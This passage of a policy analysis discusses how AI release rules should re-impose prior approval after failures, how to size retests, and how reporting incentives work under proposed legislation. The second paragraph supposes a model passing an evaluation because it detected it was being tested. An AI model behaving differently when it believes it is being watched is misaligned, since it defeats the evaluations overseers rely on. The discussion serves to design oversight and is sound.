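Sixty clean retests would give 95% confidence that fewer than one exempt release in 20 had been wrongly exempted. That may be enough for updates that developers can withdraw, but it would be far too weak for published weights.

How many developers should need approval again depends on what went wrong. If one developer hid a bad result, only that developer should need it, and the others should carry on. If a model passed because it detected that it was being tested, every developer relying on that test has the same problem, and the whole category should go back to review until officials have a better test.

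Tightening the rules should also be quicker than loosening them, because a few months of unnecessary review do much less harm than a catastrophe. In practice it is often slower. The EU, for example, twice postponed outside review of diagnostic tests already on sale. A law that ends prior approval should therefore preserve the power to restore it and enough trained reviewers to do so.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This is backwards, because keeping up with more efficient training would mean lowering the thresholds, which would take a new act of Congress.

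Automatic triggers give developers a reason not to report an incident if reporting it means they need prior approval again. Officials could reduce this incentive by giving developers that report promptly a short review of only the model involved. They could also require developers that conceal an incident to seek approval for everything they release, but they would first have to find the concealed incidents.
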